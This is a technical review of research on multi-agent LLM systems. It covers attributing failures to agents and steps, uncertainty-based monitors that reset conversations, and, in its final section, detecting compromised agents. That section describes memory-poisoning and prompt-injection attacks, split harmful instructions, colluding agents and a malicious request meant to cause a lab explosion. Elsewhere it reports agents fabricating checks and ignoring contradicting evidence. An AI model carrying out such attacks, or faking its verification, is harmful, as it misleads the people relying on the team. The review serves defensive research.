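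In other failed runs, any of several errors could be the cause. In TRAIL, a collection of annotated agent runs, 81% of 143 runs contain more than one marked error, with an average of four. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore introduces a benchmark in which expert annotators can attribute the same failure in different ways.

### The Who&When corpus

Much of the research on attribution uses Who&When, a 2025 corpus of 184 failed runs. In these runs, teams of agents were answering questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two test sets for general-purpose assistants. For each run, human annotators named the responsible agent and the decisive step.

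Of these runs, 58 come from Magentic-One, a fixed team with an orchestrator, a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. The other 126 come from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a new group of experts for each question. Papers call these two sets "hand-crafted" and "algorithm-generated". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives median run lengths of 32.5 steps for the first set and 10 for the second.

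The corpus's creators tested three ways of using a language model as the judge:

- *All at once*: the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step*: the judge reads from the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive error has just occurred. It stops at the first yes.
- *Binary search*: the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then does the same with that half until one step remains. A log of 32 steps takes five decisions.

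The original results were poor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives 53.5% accuracy for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. Identifying the agent is easier because a team has only a few agents, but it is less useful. A developer who knows only that the web surfer agent erred somewhere in 33 steps still has to find the step.

Step-by-step judging is also prone to false alarms on long logs. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, it gets past 11 of them without a false alarm only 57% of the time (0.95¹¹), so it would miss a decisive step at position 12 in at least 43% of runs.

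### Better methods and their scores

Later methods have improved considerably on these results. CHIEF builds a graph of causes and effects from the log and works backwards through it. *AgenTracer* trains an 8-billion-parameter model on failures labelled by replaying runs with corrections or by inserting faults.

ReCast, the method of Jin and colleagues, uses the activations of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as it reads the log. It compares the activations at each step with their average in successful runs, and a small trained network then ranks the steps. Because the Qwen model reads the log, ReCast doesn't need access to the internals of the agents' own models.

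The table shows the percentage of runs in which each method identified the labelled step. Jin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, CHIEF and ReCast, and Naagarajan and Streif compiled the other figures.

| Method | CaptainAgent runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed rule, reading nothing | 15.9 | 12.1 |
| All at once, original 2025 result | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| Step by step, original 2025 result | 25.5 | 7.0 |
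| All at once, GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.4 | 18.4 |
| Step by step, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| CHIEF, with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.8 | 24.1 |
| RAFFLES | 51.6 | 27.6 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 |

RAFFLES did best on CaptainAgent runs and ReCast did best on Magentic-One runs, where it beat RAFFLES by about three runs out of 58. The test conditions also differ somewhat. For example, the original 2025 tests gave the judge the correct answer to the question, while AgenTracer's 37.3% is from a test without it. CHIEF's published result on Magentic-One was 29.3%, higher than in the re-run.

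The fixed rules always name the first step for CaptainAgent and the last step for Magentic-One. Even the best original result on Magentic-One, just under 9%, was worse than always naming the last step. Naagarajan and Streif compared ten published results with such rules, allowing for the small number of runs, and found that six were clearly better than the rules.

Even the best methods identify the wrong step in about half of CaptainAgent runs and two-thirds of Magentic-One runs. A developer can use their output to decide where to start reading the log, but an automatic system that removed or retrained the named agent would often act on a wrong diagnosis. Very long logs may not fit into the judge's input, so *SAFARI* gives the judge tools to search the log and read parts of it.

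Scores on newer benchmarks are much higher, partly because the errors are easier to spot. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. The label for the faulty step is reliable because everything before it came from a run that succeeded. ReCast finds the inserted error in 91.4% of the text runs that Jin and colleagues tested.

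However, Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the wording of a single step often reveals an inserted error. They trained a simple word-based classifier that looks at one step at a time, so it cannot check a claim against earlier steps. In the two agent systems whose logs include the agents' reasoning, it found 95% and 100% of the errors. GPT-4.1 read whole runs from the second system and found 58.8%.

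In that system, a text-game agent, the reasoning also stopped after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models the researchers fine-tuned on its labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when later steps also contained reasoning. The models had evidently learned to look for where the reasoning stopped.

Results on another benchmark, AFTraj, suggest that skill at finding inserted errors does not carry over to natural ones. A classifier that saw only the current message found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Someone choosing an attribution tool for the booking team should therefore test it on failures the team produced by itself.

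### Naming the kind of failure

A developer with hundreds of failed runs may first want to know which kinds of failure are common. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) classifies them in a taxonomy called MAST, which has 14 failure modes in three categories. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), human experts examined five frameworks on 150 tasks at an early stage of the work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a language model has now used the taxonomy to label 1,642 trajectories from seven frameworks.

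| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
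| Verification and termination | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Role overstepping belongs under the failure mode "disobeying the role specification". Wang, Wen and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 95 failed runs, allowing several modes per run, and found this mode in only 7. They found disobeying the task specification in 49 and incorrect checking in 44.

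Role disobedience was therefore uncommon in these failures, so better role enforcement could have prevented at most a few of them. The result may not apply to software teams such as ChatDev, where small models often overstepped their roles. Nearly all of the 95 runs come from question-answering teams, and Magentic-One's agents have distinct tools, such as a web browser or a terminal, so they have fewer chances to do each other's jobs.

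A failure mode describes the symptom but often not the cause. In the 44 runs with incorrect checking, the original fault was a wrong decision in 16 and an invented fact in another 16. In 6 runs, a handover had garbled the task, so the checker approved a solution to the wrong problem. Telling the checker to be more careful would not have helped much in those runs. The remaining faults were misread results and defective instructions. Some faults begin in the team's design rather than with any agent.

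### Where the faults entered in 95 failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 88 runs from Who&When and 7 from the collection behind MAST to learn where errors start, how they spread and whether the agents could have noticed them. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, later evidence of that fault and any response.

A run outside the 95, from a simulated software company, illustrates the approach. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two results on its screen showed what had happened, but it used neither. The run ended with a missing program, but the fault was the agent's decision to rename an account instead of looking up the colleague.

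Faults usually occurred early in a run. In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 42% of all 95 runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact, a search result or a check it had never performed.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained a message or result that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of these 68 (88%), an agent had this evidence in its input and did not act on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One checker noted that the distances it had received were "simulated" and still reported the places as verified.

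An agent or tool flagged that something was wrong in 29 runs (31%). None of the responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically the team changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. For example, Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected that the team was stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but the team then got stuck in a slightly different loop.

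The study's design almost guarantees that it would find no successful responses. The sample contains only failed runs, and the fault recorded for each run is one whose consequences lasted to the end. If the team had fully repaired a fault, the run might have succeeded and never entered the sample, or the researchers would have recorded a different fault. The agents did repair some real errors along the way. The study therefore shows what unsuccessful responses look like, but not how often responses succeed. Estimating that rate, or testing whether a monitor can predict failure while a run is in progress, would also require successful runs.

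Another weakness is that a language model did the annotation. The researchers had one separate instance of Anthropic's Claude annotate each run, using a written protocol and a worked example. No person annotated a sample for comparison. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that model judges can disagree about the details of a failure even when given the same inputs, so a second instance might have given different answers. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs.

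The human labels in Who&When provide a partial check on Claude's starting points, which were within one step of the labelled decisive step in 52 of 88 runs (59%). In a nine-step run, two steps picked at random would be that close 31% of the time, so the agreement is better than chance but far from complete. Claude chose an earlier step than the human annotators in 37 runs and a later one in 11.

Some of this disagreement may arise because Claude and the human annotators were answering different questions. For example, a false assumption might enter the plan at step 2 and cause a wrong search at step 8. Claude would record step 2, but a human annotator might choose step 8 because the agent could still have searched correctly then. If correcting the plan would also have saved the run, step 2 is the decisive step by the formal definition, and the human label is too late.

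### An answer that no agent wrote

Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the text of all 184 Who&When runs for a particular error message, a check that does not depend on Claude's judgement. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%), the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator, which stopped the team. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. None of the CaptainAgent runs crashed this way.

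Human annotators blamed the orchestrator in 4 of those 25 runs and another agent, mostly the web surfer, in the other 21. Each label has to name an agent, so none of them can record the crash.

The labels may be right about the web surfer. It may have opened the wrong page 20 steps earlier and left the team with little chance of finding the answer. But that step was decisive only if correcting it would have made the run succeed, and the log alone doesn't show whether the filter would have stopped the corrected run too.

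These runs make up 43% of the Magentic-One part of the corpus, so they also affect its accuracy figures. A method gets no credit for correctly attributing the answer to the software, but may score a point for attributing it to the web surfer. Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend marking such runs in benchmarks and reporting them separately from agents' errors in evaluations. If the booking team's log recorded only the agents' messages, a developer would not see a crash of this kind and might rewrite the tester's prompt when the fault was in the provider's filter.

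## Predicting failure from an agent's uncertainty and restarting the conversation

Tracing a failure to one step helps only later runs. Barbi and colleagues tried to save the current run by predicting failure while the team was still working and restarting the conversation before an agent did something it couldn't undo. Their monitor measures how undecided the model is when it names a suspect or an amount, and uses the results of earlier games to judge whether that indecision predicts failure. It doesn't check whether the agent's message is true.

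Barbi and colleagues posted the paper in February 2025 and revised it in July. They tested the method on a detective game they created and a fishing simulation. The version published that July also includes a test on a team that writes code. Most of the evidence comes from the detective game.

### The detective game

WhoDunitEnv resembles the board game *Guess Who?*. Each game has a line-up of suspects with random attributes, such as hat colour, hobby and mood, and one suspect is the culprit. The agents take turns until one accuses a suspect or the turns run out. The team wins only if it accuses the culprit.

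The asymmetric version has two agents, the Accuser and Intel. The Accuser has an exact description of the culprit but no information about the suspects. Intel has descriptions of all ten suspects but doesn't know which one is the culprit. The Accuser can ask whether a particular suspect has a particular attribute, ask for general information, or accuse someone. Intel can answer yes or no, or it can choose an attribute and list every suspect who has it, even if the Accuser asked about something else. Together they have 31 turns.

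In one published game, the culprit plays basketball and has blue eyes, a brown hat, long hair and a sad mood. Over the first ten turns, Intel lists the suspects who play basketball (1, 3, 5, 8 and 9), those with brown eyes (everyone except 3 and 8) and those with a black hat (1, 5, 8 and 10). Only suspect 3 plays basketball and has neither brown eyes nor a black hat, so the Accuser could win on its next turn.

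Instead, the Accuser keeps asking about suspect 3, and Intel often replies with a list about another attribute. One list names suspects 1, 4, 8 and 9 as the happy ones. Moods are either happy or sad, so suspect 3 must be sad. But when the Accuser asks directly whether suspect 3 is sad, Intel answers no. On turn 25, the Accuser accepts this answer, gives up on suspect 3 and asks for information that might point to somebody else. Nobody else fits, and the false answer will stay in the channel for the rest of the game.

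In the symmetric version, all the agents have the same role and can share a fact, skip or accuse. Each one sees all 20 suspects and holds three facts about the culprit that the others don't have. The team has 20 turns.

The researchers noticed that the models often struggled when the prompt contained words such as "accuse" and "culprit", possibly because of their safety training, so they instead asked the agents to give an award to a "winner". The rules are otherwise the same.

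### The fishing task

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether agents can share a limited resource. The agents fish from one lake. In each round, every agent decides how much to catch, and then they all discuss their plans in ordinary language. The remaining fish double before the next round, but never exceed the original stock. If R₀ is the original stock and R* is what remains after a round, the next round starts with

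R = min(2R*, R₀).

Suppose the lake starts with 100 fish. If the agents catch 50 in total, the other 50 double and the lake is full again. If they catch 80, the next round starts with 40. The team survives if the stock stays above 5 for 12 rounds.

Measuring survival alone would reward a team that hardly fished, so GovSim also measures efficiency. A team that catches half of a full lake every round takes c = 12 × R₀ ÷ 2 fish, or 600 in the example. Efficiency is 1 − max(0, c − total catch) ÷ c, so a team that catches 300 fish has an efficiency of 50%.

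### Measuring indecision

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. When the Accuser is about to write a suspect's number, these probabilities show how strongly the model favours one suspect over the others.

Barbi and colleagues summarise the probabilities with three statistics, all based on the "surprise" of a token, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. Surprise is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when the token is unlikely.

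- *Entropy* is the average surprise: H = −Σ p · ln p.
- *Varentropy* is the variance of the surprise: V = Σ p · (ln p + H)².
- *Kurtosis* shows how far that variance comes from rare, extreme values: K = Σ p · (−ln p − H)⁴ ÷ V².

(The paper's appendix has a minus sign in front of the varentropy sum. This must be a misprint, because a variance can't be negative.)

Suppose the model gives suspect 3 a probability of 0.95 and suspect 8 a probability of 0.05. The entropy is 0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 2.996, or about 0.20 nats, the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the model instead gives three suspects probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is about 1.08 nats.

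| Probabilities | Entropy | Varentropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 18.1 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.03 | 2.1 |

Varentropy is much higher here for the more confident model. It is zero both when a model is certain and when it is split evenly between its options, and it peaks in between, when one option is clearly the most likely and a few others are unlikely. High varentropy can therefore be a good or a bad sign, so the monitor has to learn from examples what it means in a given game.

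The agents write out their reasoning before choosing an action, so they may mention several suspects in one turn. The monitor calculates the statistics at every position where the agent writes a suspect's number, or an amount of fish in GovSim, and keeps the highest value of each statistic. If an Accuser mentions suspects at four positions with entropies of 0.05, 0.20, 1.08 and 0.10, the monitor records an entropy of 1.08 for that turn, even if the agent was confident in its final choice. An agent that mentions more suspects has more chances to produce a high value.

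The monitor also uses the turn number, because uncertainty is a worse sign near the end of a game than at the start. At the start, it hardly matters which suspect the Accuser asks about, so the Accuser could spread its probability evenly over all ten, with an entropy of 2.30, and still be playing well.

### Training the monitor

The detective games come in three separate sets: 210 for training, 90 for validation and 180 for testing. The procedure has five steps:

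1. Run the training games without interventions and record the statistics on every turn. Label each turn 1 if the team went on to win that game and 0 if it lost.
2. Rescale each feature to run from −1 to 1, then add powers and products of the features up to some degree between 1 and 5. With one statistic x, the turn number t and degree 2, the predicted chance of winning is f = b₀ + b₁x + b₂t + b₃x² + b₄xt + b₅t². The product xt allows the same indecision to count for more late in the game.
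3. Find the coefficients by ridge regression, which minimises Σ(y − f)² + λ · Σb², where y is the label. The second term penalises large coefficients, so that the formula doesn't follow the quirks of the training games too closely.
4. Try different combinations of statistics, degrees and thresholds on the validation games, and keep the combination with the largest expected gain. A candidate gets credit for a lost game if it raises an alarm on any turn. It loses credit for missing a lost game or raising an alarm during a won one.
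5. In the test games, calculate f on each turn and trigger an intervention if it falls below the threshold τ.

The labels are crude because every turn of a lost game counts as a failure, including the ten sensible turns at the start of the sample game. The monitor therefore learns which turns tend to occur in losing games, not which contain a mistake.

Each model needed its own monitors, and the best formulas have little in common. For Qwen-2.5-72B, they had degree 1 and used varentropy for the Accuser and entropy for Intel. For Llama-3.1-70B's Accuser, the best formula used varentropy, kurtosis and the turn number, and had degree 5 and 56 coefficients. For GPT-4o's Accuser, it used only entropy and the turn number, with degree 3. The thresholds ranged from 0.36 to 0.55. The study seems to offer no single measure of uncertainty that a developer could apply to another team without new training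 games.

With so many combinations and only 90 validation games, the winning combination may have won partly by chance. This doesn't inflate the reported results, because they come from the 180 test games.

### What a reset deletes

In the detective game, sharing information does no permanent damage, so a trigger restarts the whole game with the same suspects and culprit. The agents don't know there was an earlier attempt. In the sample game, a reset on turn 25 would delete Intel's false answer about suspect 3 and all its true answers.

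Restarting would also give the agents more time. With up to two resets, Qwen's games averaged 42.5 turns, counting all attempts. The limit is 31, so it evidently starts over with each reset.

The researchers capped the number of resets at one or two. In the asymmetric game, the Accuser and Intel have separate monitors and caps, so a team with a cap of one can restart up to twice. GovSim teams can't put fish back in the lake, so a reset there deletes only the latest discussion, and the agents repeat it.

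Barbi and colleagues also tried a smaller intervention in the asymmetric game, in which they kept the conversation and had only the flagged agent redo its step. This didn't help. In the paper's first version, Qwen won 56.6% of games this way, against 59.8% without any intervention. The proceedings version gives 61.3% for what appears to be the same test, with no explanation for the change. Both figures are close enough to 59.8% that the real effect could be zero.

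The sample game suggests why. If the Accuser redoes turn 25, it reads the same false answer about suspect 3 and will probably draw the same conclusion. The agent that triggers the alarm may be reacting sensibly to another agent's mistake.

### Results in the detective game

Monitored resets raised the success rate for all three models in both versions of the game. The table shows the percentage of games each team won, averaged over four runs of the same 180 test games for Qwen and Llama and three for GPT-4o.

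| Game and intervention | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric, none | 59.8 | 53.6 | 62.0 |
| Asymmetric, random reset | 62.5 | 54.7 | 62.6 |
| Asymmetric, cap of one | 70.1 | 64.3 | 68.3 |
| Asymmetric, cap of two | 72.2 | 69.0 | 69.2 |
| Symmetric, none | 61.5 | 56.4 | 67.2 |
| Symmetric, random reset | 64.2 | 60.0 | 67.4 |
| Symmetric, cap of one | 66.1 | 63.5 | 71.3 |

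Allowing at most one restart produced gains over no intervention of 6 to 11 percentage points in the asymmetric game and 4 to 7 in the symmetric game. Allowing a second restart helped further only in the asymmetric game. Barbi and colleagues suggest that the symmetric game's more structured messages leave less room for communication errors.

GPT-4o's 69.2% success rate is doubtful. For all three runs behind it, the appendix lists a success rate higher than the precision (the share of accusations that were correct). That is impossible, because a team can't win without making an accusation. If the two columns were accidentally swapped, the success rate would be 64.6%, which is lower than with a cap of one.

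The researchers also varied the number of suspects for Llama in the asymmetric game, using the monitor they had trained on games with ten.

| Suspects | Gain with a cap of one (points) | Gain with a cap of two (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.0 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 15.4 |
| 14 | 11.7 | 17.4 |

The monitor didn't need retraining when the line-up grew or shrank. This is modest generalisation, since the rules, the prompts and the model stayed the same. The gain of "up to 17.4%" in the paper's abstract comes from the games with 14 suspects and a cap of two.

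Resets add turns and therefore require more computation. On average, games in the asymmetric version became 1.6 times as long with a cap of one reset and 1.9 times as long with a cap of two. Games in the symmetric version became 1.4 and 1.6 times as long, respectively.

### What the random resets rule out

A team might do better after a reset simply because it gets a second try. To test this, Barbi and colleagues built a control that resets the conversation with the same probability on every turn, whatever the agents are doing. They chose the probability that worked best on the validation games.

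The random resets raised Qwen's success rate by 2.7 points, although a reset at an arbitrary moment should make no difference on average. If Qwen wins about 60% of fresh games, it should also win about 60% of restarted ones, so the resets should lose about as many games as they save. Some of the gain may be chance, as each rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The random resets may also have helped because they had more chances to trigger in long games, which are probably more likely to be going badly.

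Monitored resets beat random ones by 7.6 points for Qwen, 9.6 for Llama and 5.7 for GPT-4o in the asymmetric game. Qwen's monitored games were also slightly shorter, at 31.7 turns compared with 34.3. The timing of the resets must have mattered, because neither the second attempt nor the extra computation can explain the lead.

The success rate also depended on the quality of the monitor. It was 69.3% when the researchers replaced Qwen's monitor with the one that had come second on the validation games. With the worst of the trained monitors it was 62.0%, about the same as with random resets.

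The evidence is weaker in the symmetric game, where the monitor's lead over random resets was only 1.9 points for Qwen, 3.5 for Llama and 3.9 for GPT-4o. All three differences favor the monitor, but any one of them could be due to chance.

The control allowed only one random reset, so it doesn't provide a comparison for the teams allowed two. A second random reset might also have helped a little, so Qwen's 72.2%, Llama's 69.0% and the headline gain of 17.4 points may be partly due to the extra reset itself. The results with a cap of one are more reliable.

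### Wrong accusations and lost time

A team can lose the game by accusing the wrong suspect or by running out of turns. The paper presents its method mainly as a way of stopping a confused agent before it acts, so wrong accusations should become rarer. The published success and precision rates make it possible to check this, because dividing one by the other gives the share of games in which anybody made an accusation. The results for the asymmetric game, in per cent and rounded, are:

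| Model and intervention | Right suspect | Wrong suspect | No accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 60 | 17 | 23 |
| Qwen, random reset | 63 | 18 | 19 |
| Qwen, cap of one | 70 | 16 | 14 |
| Qwen, cap of two | 72 | 21 | 6 |
| Llama, none | 54 | 18 | 28 |
| Llama, random reset | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| Llama, cap of one | 64 | 20 | 15 |
| Llama, cap of two | 69 | 21 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, none | 62 | 38 | 0 |
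| GPT-4o, random reset | 63 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, cap of one | 68 | 31 | 1 |

For Qwen and Llama, nearly all of the improvement came from games that would otherwise have run out of turns. Wrong accusations hardly changed with a cap of one, and were more common with a cap of two than without any intervention. The resets mostly helped teams that were stuck, like the one in the sample game, by giving them a clean channel and another 31 turns.

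Some of the monitor's gain may come from the turn number, which is always one of its inputs. A game that has reached turn 25 of 31 without an accusation is likely to fail however confident the agents are. A rule that restarts every game at, say, turn 22 might achieve much of the same gain without using any probabilities. Random resets don't test this, since they ignore the turn number, and the paper reports no monitor that uses the turn number alone.

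Two results suggest that uncertainty does contribute something. Qwen's worst monitor also had access to the turn number and did no better than random resets, although a badly chosen threshold could explain that. The stronger evidence is from GPT-4o, which almost always made an accusation within the limit and so had no lost time to recover. Monitored resets still reduced its wrong accusations from 38% to 31% of games, while random resets barely changed them.

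### What set off the alarms

Barbi and colleagues examined 50 triggers from Llama's asymmetric games to find out what was going wrong at the time.

| What they found | Triggers |
|---|---|
| Hallucination: an agent had shared false information | 24 (48%) |
| Collapse: an agent kept asking about one suspect although it had the answer | 8 (16%) |
| Role loss: an agent lost track of its part in the game | 4 (8%) |
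| Recall failure: the Accuser forgot something Intel had told it | 2 (4%) |
| No visible problem | 12 (24%) |

The sample game is their example of a hallucination. In their example of collapse, Intel has already listed suspect 6 among those with brown eyes, but the Accuser still asks whether suspect 6 has green eyes.

The 12 triggers with no visible problem may be false triggers, which would put the monitor's precision at 76% for detecting some kind of trouble. I think this number means little without a comparison, because Llama's agents may make this kind of mistake so often that a random sample of turns would also contain many. The researchers didn't examine turns that didn't trigger the monitor, so we can't tell how much better than random it was at finding mistakes.

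When games ran without interventions, the monitors sometimes raised alarms, usually early, in games that the team went on to win. The researchers think the agents had made a mistake and then recovered. A reset would have interrupted these games unnecessarily. The monitors also missed some failures, as 20% of games ended in failure without an alarm. Since the teams lost between 38% and 46% of their games without interventions, the monitors missed roughly half of the failures.

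Only 8% of the triggers involved an agent losing its role, so the method is a weak test for role overstepping. An agent can do another agent's job with complete confidence. It can also be confidently wrong about a fact, and then any alarm has to come from a later agent that has trouble reconciling the message with the others.

A fixed rule could work better than a measure of uncertainty for some errors. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) checks whether every figure an agent states can be traced to a result it received from a tool. A similar rule in the detective game could compare Intel's answers with its earlier lists. It would have found the contradiction about suspect 3's mood immediately and shown which message to correct.

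### Fishing and code

The abstract reports a gain of 20% in the fishing games, where the survival rate with Qwen-1.5-110B rose from 35% to 55%. Each condition had only 20 games, so the difference is between 7 and 11 surviving teams. The 95% confidence intervals, 35 ± 20 and 55 ± 22, overlap heavily. If resets had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear in about a third of such experiments.

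The average team lasted 8.6 rounds with resets and 7.5 without. Efficiency was about the same, at 48.8% with resets and 49.4% without, so the teams with resets caught no more fish. The GPT-4o teams survived every game with or without the monitor. Their efficiency rose from 69.1% to 76.0% with the monitor, but the intervals again overlapped.

The researchers had already extended the test from 5 games to 20. They didn't run hundreds because each game took about three hours with Qwen and cost about $8 with GPT-4o. They report no random resets for this task, so even a real gain might have come just from holding the discussion twice. The test was demanding in one respect, since all but one of the test lakes started with more fish than any lake in the training games.

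The experiment on code appears only in the later version of the paper, published in *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop for Research on Agent Language Models* (2025). It uses a team of six agents running on Llama-3.1-70B. Four programmers with different roles each submit a solution. A judge then writes feedback on the solutions while another agent writes tests, and the programmers try again using both. When the monitor raises an alarm during this exchange, the judge and the test writer must write new feedback and tests.

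Barbi and colleagues trained the monitor on HumanEval's small programming problems, then tested it on 279 newer problems from another collection, LiveCodeBench.

| Method | HumanEval solved | LiveCodeBench solved |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 80.5% | 18.2% |
| Team without monitor | 81.6% | 19.3% |
| Team with monitor | 83.5% | 21.8% |

Barbi and colleagues report a gain of 2.5 points on LiveCodeBench in the abstract, or about seven problems. But the text next to the table gives 20.4% without the monitor and 21.6% with it, a gain of 1.2 points, or three or four problems. With 279 problems, either difference could easily be chance. The HumanEval result is no better as evidence, because the researchers used the same benchmark to train and choose the monitor. There is no random control here either.

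Unfortunately, the benefit is smallest on the code task, which is the closest of the three to work that people give to agent teams. The intervention may delete too little, since it replaces the judge's feedback but leaves the programmers' earlier solutions in place. The problems may also be too hard for the model, in which case another round of feedback would not help much.

### Using the method on another team

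A developer building this monitor for the booking team would need several hundred finished runs, each reliably labeled as a success or failure. In the detective game, the culprit's identity is stored in the software, so runs can be labeled automatically. For a booking program, somebody would have to check whether each delivered version met the customer's requirements.

Training a monitor also requires that some of those runs succeeded. In Piatti and colleagues' tests of GovSim, Llama-3-70B and Qwen-1.5-72B almost never sustained the lake's fish stock, so Barbi and colleagues had no successful runs to train a monitor on. A reset would have been useless for those teams anyway, because another attempt would almost certainly have failed too. Whether resets help overall depends on how many failing runs they rescue and how many succeeding runs they spoil.

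The monitor needs only the model's ten highest token probabilities at each position. This is less access than a probe on the activations needs, and it allowed the researchers to include GPT-4o, a closed model. However, not every provider of closed models releases these probabilities.

The developer also has to decide where to measure them. A suspect's number is an obvious place, because the game depends on it. In the booking team, the reviewer's verdict of "accept" or "change" could work too. The choice is much less clear when the programmer writes a plan in ordinary prose. A sentence such as the one about when a meeting ends may be decisive even if the programmer was not uncertain about any single word in it.

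A reset can only remove errors that might not happen again. Intel probably wouldn't repeat its false answer about suspect 3 in a new game. But if the programmer's prompt is ambiguous about back-to-back meetings, a restarted team will read the same prompt and may well make the same mistake.

### Newer models and later monitors

Barbi and colleagues ran the detective game on models from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a re-run on newer ones by October 2026, although a small replication would be easy to overlook. A re-run would be worth doing because newer models might fail less often and in different ways. A current model might notice on turn 11 that only suspect 3 is left, and a team that wins nearly every game leaves few failures to train a monitor on. The remaining failures might also come from agents that are wrong but certain. A re-run should be inexpensive, since 180 games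 with GPT-4o took about an hour and cost about $30.

Later work has used the general idea but has not tested this monitor. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a method that scores each step as it appears. When a step scores above a threshold and the system can replay it, the method reruns the team from that step with added information about the suspected fault. Unlike a full reset, this keeps the earlier work. It also gives the agent new information, which the failed attempt to redo one agent's step did not.

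Other monitors use different signals. According to *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, PrefixGuard scores unfinished runs without calling a language model, and probes on a model's activations can predict eventual failure from the first round, well before it shows in the agents' behaviour. The paper notes that these results are not comparable with its own because the agents, tasks and failures all differ.

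*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists as open questions which live signals best predict an agent's failure and how to set the threshold for stepping in. It gives the entropy of the agent's actions as one candidate signal.

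## Detecting compromised agents

The monitor in the detective game works only if an agent in trouble becomes uncertain. A compromised agent may not become uncertain, because it can do its normal work fluently and with complete confidence using instructions, memory or inputs that an attacker has altered.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that has to name the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. One agent identifies the author as J. R. R. Tolkien, a second looks up his birthplace, and a third works out the country. An attacker has planted a false entry in the second agent's memory, so it reports "England" and the team gives that answer instead of South Africa.

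The agent that reported the false birthplace was doing its job, and its message looks completely ordinary.

Attackers can reach an agent through the text it reads, the results its tools return and the memories it stores. Xu and colleagues tried all three routes on teams without defences, and between 85% and 91% of the attacks succeeded. On a set of common-sense questions, the attacks cut the share of correct answers from 98.9% to 16.1%.

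Researchers have looked for signs of compromise in the agents' messages, in the way influence spreads between agents, and in the models' activations.

### Reading the messages

The simplest way to detect a compromised agent is to give the team's messages to a language model and ask whether any agent is working against the team. This method works with closed models, and it can produce a reason that a person can check.

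How well a model can identify a malicious agent from a team's records depends on the prompt. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol on teams of four agents, one of them malicious. With a prompt adapted from the work on Who&When, which told the model to find who made the mistake, it named the right agent in 64% of runs. This rose to 96% when the prompt listed an attacker's possible aims (a wrong answer, higher costs or stolen information).

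The gap between the two prompts was largest for attacks in which no agent made an ordinary mistake. When the malicious agent asked another agent for its stored records of earlier tasks, the model identified the malicious agent in 14% of runs with the general prompt and in all runs with the tailored one. The tailored prompt also included the number of steps and the time taken, which probably helped the model recognise attacks meant to raise costs.

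Some attacks leave nothing suspicious in any single message. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe such attacks in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of agent teams. An attacker can split harmful instructions into pieces that look harmless separately, or use true reports that together lead a group to a false conclusion. Two compromised agents can also coordinate through messages that look routine, so their agreement is not independent evidence. In the Tolkien example, the detector would have to know where Tolkien was born or compare the message with a source the attacker had not altered.

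### What suspicion costs

A developer can also make the agents themselves suspicious of messages. This needs no separate detector, but a suspicious agent may refuse legitimate requests.

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different roles. Once the agents had started a normal research task, one received a malicious request intended to cause an explosion in the laboratory. The agents sometimes passed the request on in their own words, so it could reach an agent able to carry it out.

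The researchers tested two kinds of defence, each in a passive and an active version:

- *Safety instructions* in the prompt. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to stop such messages from spreading.
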